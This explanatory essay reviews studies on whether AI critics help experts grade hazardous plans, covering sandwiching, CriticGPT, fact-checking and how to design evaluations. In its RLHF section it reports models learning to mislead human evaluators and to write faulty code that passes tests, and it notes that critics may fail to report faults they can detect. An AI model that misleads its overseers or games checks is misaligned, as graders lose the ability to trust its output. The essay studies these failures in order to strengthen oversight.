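People can often confirm a fault that they would not have found themselves. Suppose the chef finds 40% of the faults in long plans by herself, an AI critic points out 70% of them, and she can confirm 90% of those. If she and the critic don't tend to miss the same faults, she will catch 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or about 78%.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can help too. Perhaps nobody knows enough to grade the whole cake plan, but a food chemist can check the buttercream and a decorator the flowers. An AI system could split the plan into claims, find a source for each and leave the verdicts to people.

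In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to point out faults in summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more faults with the critiques. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, the critiques also helped readers find the intended fault 50% more often. But readers with critiques may have searched less themselves. They took about as many faults from the model's list as unassisted readers found in total, which implies that they added only about half that number of their own.

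*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment based on "sandwiching", a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Sandwiching uses a model that is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so experts didn't need to mark the answers.

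| | Exam questions | Questions about a long story, with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, which simple deference to it would not explain. Some asked about each option in a new chat to expose contradictions, or asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

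However, these averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who outscored the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real grader would not see. Because the assisted participants still scored below the experts, the experiment can't show whether AI helps experts exceed their own limit.

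*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* provides better evidence about skilled reviewers. For this paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

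The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The difference may overstate the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and some people may have accepted a wrong critique.

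The largest recent test in the sciences is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers (30 in biology) from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and others from AI. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

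The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers, which could list at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers listed 8.8 on average. But specialists could recognise valid points that other specialists had missed, and the argument that AI raises the limit of expert grading depends on this. The study didn't test whether reading the criticisms improved anyone's overall verdict on a paper.

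Expert review leaves many errors for a critic to find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. More than half of the reported mistakes were in mathematics or formulas, which a reader can often check by redoing the working.

### What people do when the help is wrong

The benefit of AI help depends on whether people can ignore it when it is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people recruited online checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI helper searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The helper alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the people.

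The team kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and used people's votes for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so the combination reached 89.3% accuracy overall. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, the combination reached 91.3%.

Showing people more of the AI's output didn't help further. With only search results and quotations, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and didn't fall on those it had misjudged. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly below the unassisted level where it was wrong, even though the interface warned them that the AI could be mistaken. The quotations slightly raised the limit on these people's accuracy, but when they saw the verdicts,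 they partly substituted the AI's judgment for their own.

In a later round, after the same pool of people had gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and even the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. Specialists might likewise gain little from help that works well for beginners. But the task was to check single sentences against web sources, and help could matter more when grading a long technical plan.

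Experts also miss many of an AI judge's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in the judge's output and objected to 10% of its correct output. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases when the judge was wrong and 17% when it was right. Experts who change their ratings this rarely are fairly safe from the judge's mistakes but also get little benefit from it.

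People may find it hardest to stay alert when the AI is nearly always right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls it non-trivial to give judges useful help when they know the AI is usually but not always correct. As with anchoring in expert samples, graders can reduce the risk by recording their own verdict before they see the AI's.

### The case that the ceiling only moves

AI critics invent faults, and CriticGPT reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. People working with the critic produced fewer false reports than the critic did alone, but they didn't find more of the serious bugs. They helped mainly by removing bad comments, which they first had to recognise as bad. Graders can't test an objection to a dangerous protocol by carrying out the protocol, the way a programmer can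 test a reported bug by running the code.

A critic may also err consistently in one direction. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested how eight language models rated the severity of 240 reported software flaws. With every prompting method, the models overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included worked examples, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. A security expert who accepted those ratings would spend time on minor problems, and in a hazard test the same tendency would make harmless answers look dangerous.

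AI help can also give experts more to check. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), security testers with access to language models produced 173% more valid findings than testers without them. But expert checking remained the bottleneck, and experts had to examine 411 candidate findings from the assisted group, compared with 139 from the unassisted group. Some of the assisted reports made unsupported claims or attributed a real flaw to the wrong system.

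Missing steps are harder to flag than wrong ones, because there is no text to point to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Omissions matter when grading a hazardous plan, because one missing step could make the rest useless. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and pooling the systems' output may produce more of them.

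Splitting an answer into claims can hide faults that appear only when the parts are combined. A decorator who checks page 3 of a cake plan and a food chemist who checks page 9 may both approve what they read, even if the two pages conflict. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs that could conflict, and checking each part separately examines none of them. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT mostly on short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many lines. The scientists in the Nature study found that AI reviewers lost track of content across long papers and supplementary files.

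Graders could avoid depending on the AI's flags by reading everything, but then the AI saves them little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people overseeing an AI grader of student tests began by regrading every test themselves. Some suggested concentrating on a subset, such as borderline cases, which would save work but leave errors elsewhere unnoticed. Even a grader who reads the whole answer may focus on what the AI mentions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which proposes ways for people to supervise AI reviews, describes early evidence that detailed critiques influence which issues people attend to.

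An AI critic may also fail to report a fault it could detect. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' written critiques were catching up with their ability to tell flawed answers from good ones. An evaluator could therefore ask the critic for a list of faults and the probability that the answer contains one. If the probability is high but the list is empty, an expert should read the whole answer.

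An AI critic doesn't help if it shares the tested model's gaps. A critic from another developer may share them too, since Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement. Extra critics may also add few new ideas. In the Nature study, two AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

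Training can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If people can't tell that an answer is wrong, training may reward it as much as a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects evaluators. They trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

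| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. The story models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test a student wrote. The models became better at convincing these evaluators even though they had trained only on substitutes for human approval, never on the evaluators' own verdicts.

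Later work has cast doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short. In about 86% to 88% of the examples, the model no longer had the information it needed to answer. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

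Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, but used a newer model and supplied the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on other details as well as the missing text. The researchers did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

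The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that shortening long texts is common, and that a reward model without access to the story represents people who have no time to read a long source.

The criticism makes the experiment a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But graders of hazardous plans can also lack the information needed to tell whether an answer is right, so a developer that used their approval as a training reward could create the same problem. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and the wrong answers from those models misled people far less often.

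AI critics could learn to be persuasive in the same way, since developers may train them on people's ratings too. OpenAI trained CriticGPT like this, but the raters knew which bugs had been planted, so they could more easily tell a critique that found the bug from one that only sounded good.

### Planted errors of graded difficulty

An evaluator can plant errors in sound answers and compare how many of them experts catch with and without AI help. The totals alone don't show whether the limit has risen. Suppose experts alone catch 40% of subtle errors, and an AI critic flags 70% of them and marks the other passages as sound. The table shows two possible results.

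| Passage | Graded correctly by experts alone | With AI, if the ceiling rises | With AI, if it only moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle error that the AI flags | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Subtle error in a passage the AI calls sound | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Sound passage where the AI invents an error | 90% | 85% | 30% |

Experts with AI help catch 68% of the subtle errors in both cases, but in the last column they mostly repeat the AI's verdict. The evaluator therefore has to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as Jain and colleagues did.

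Varying the difficulty shows where experts reach their limit, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) provide a model for this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as contradictions. They also ran the AI reviewers on clean copies to measure the false-alarm rate, which was below 10% for most systems.

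The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning, and detection rates were generally higher for more severe errors. Detection also depended heavily on the model used as the critic. With the same short prompt, three leading models caught 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. An expert can also check the retrieved papers.

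Zubeldia and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, so an evaluator would also need to test experts working alone and experts with AI help. Some planted errors should be omissions or conflicts between distant parts of an answer. AI help has raised the limit if experts who use it catch harder errors without doing worse where the AI flags nothing or is wrong.

The test stops working when nobody can plant a realistic error of the required difficulty. Language models inserted the errors in the 30 papers, so the test included only errors that a model could generate. Natural mistakes may differ. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than the natural bugs in their other test set. A stronger model's own mistakes might be subtler than either.

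### Known answers withheld from the graders

Evaluators can also use questions whose answers they know but the expert graders don't, such as the results of harmless unpublished experiments. The experts grade a model's answers with and without AI help and state their confidence. If experts with help are more accurate than both the AI and the experts without help, and their confidence matches their accuracy, the AI has probably raised the limit of their grading. If their accuracy only matches the AI's while their confidence rises sharply, they are probably deferring to it.

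Access to the model made people in the sandwiching experiment more accurate, but also overconfident. Their accuracy on exam questions rose from 57% to 75%, while their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Datasets of flawed answers can serve the same purpose. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) contains flawed solutions to hard problems, and specialists have confirmed the errors. Language models sometimes outperformed the human experts on it, so AI help could raise the experts' scores. But their scores would also rise if they only copied the AI.

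The test doesn't work if the AI helper saw the answers during training. It also needs someone who knows the answers. Only a few people could write more questions like the expert biology ones in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, or settle disputes about the answer key.

### Junior graders against senior experts

A sandwiching test for hazard grading could have general biologists grade answers with AI help, then compare their grades with those of specialists. The AI might match the specialists by itself, so the comparison should focus on answers where the AI's own verdict differs from theirs. If the biologists agree with the specialists on most of those answers, they are using the help well rather than repeating the AI's errors.

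This test can show that AI help brings juniors closer to seniors, but not that it takes seniors beyond their own limit. It also uses the seniors' grades as the correct answers, so if an assisted junior finds a fault that a senior missed, it counts as the junior's mistake.

Evaluators can learn from those disagreements by asking the specialists to reconsider. If a specialist independently confirms the fault and changes the verdict, the AI's help revealed a fault the specialist couldn't have found alone. If the specialist finds the argument plausible but can't confirm it, the disagreement remains unresolved.

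### Checking verdicts against outcomes

Experiments can sometimes show which verdict was right. Graders could predict, with and without AI help, whether harmless protocols will work, and a laboratory could then test them. AI help raises the limit of expert grading if it makes these predictions more accurate, but not if it only makes graders more confident or more likely to agree.

Checking a grader's prediction against laboratory results can take a lot of effort. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. If a grader had read the models' answers and predicted a large benefit, this result would not have supported the prediction. But with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't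 rule out that access more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require about 430 people in each group.

An attempt can fail even when the instructions are correct, because the person may carry them out badly. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having experienced staff or a robot follow the protocol, but the result is then weaker evidence of how much the answer would help a novice.

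The most dangerous plans will have no outcome to check, and above the limit of expert grading nobody can supply the right verdict either. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this difficulty for scalable oversight in general. Evaluators therefore have to extrapolate from problems with known answers. If AI help adds 20 points to experts' accuracy on easy problems, 19 on harder ones and 18 on the hardest available, it will probably also help on slightly harder ones. If the gains are 20, 10 and 2 points, evaluators have no reason to expect any benefit beyond the range they tested.
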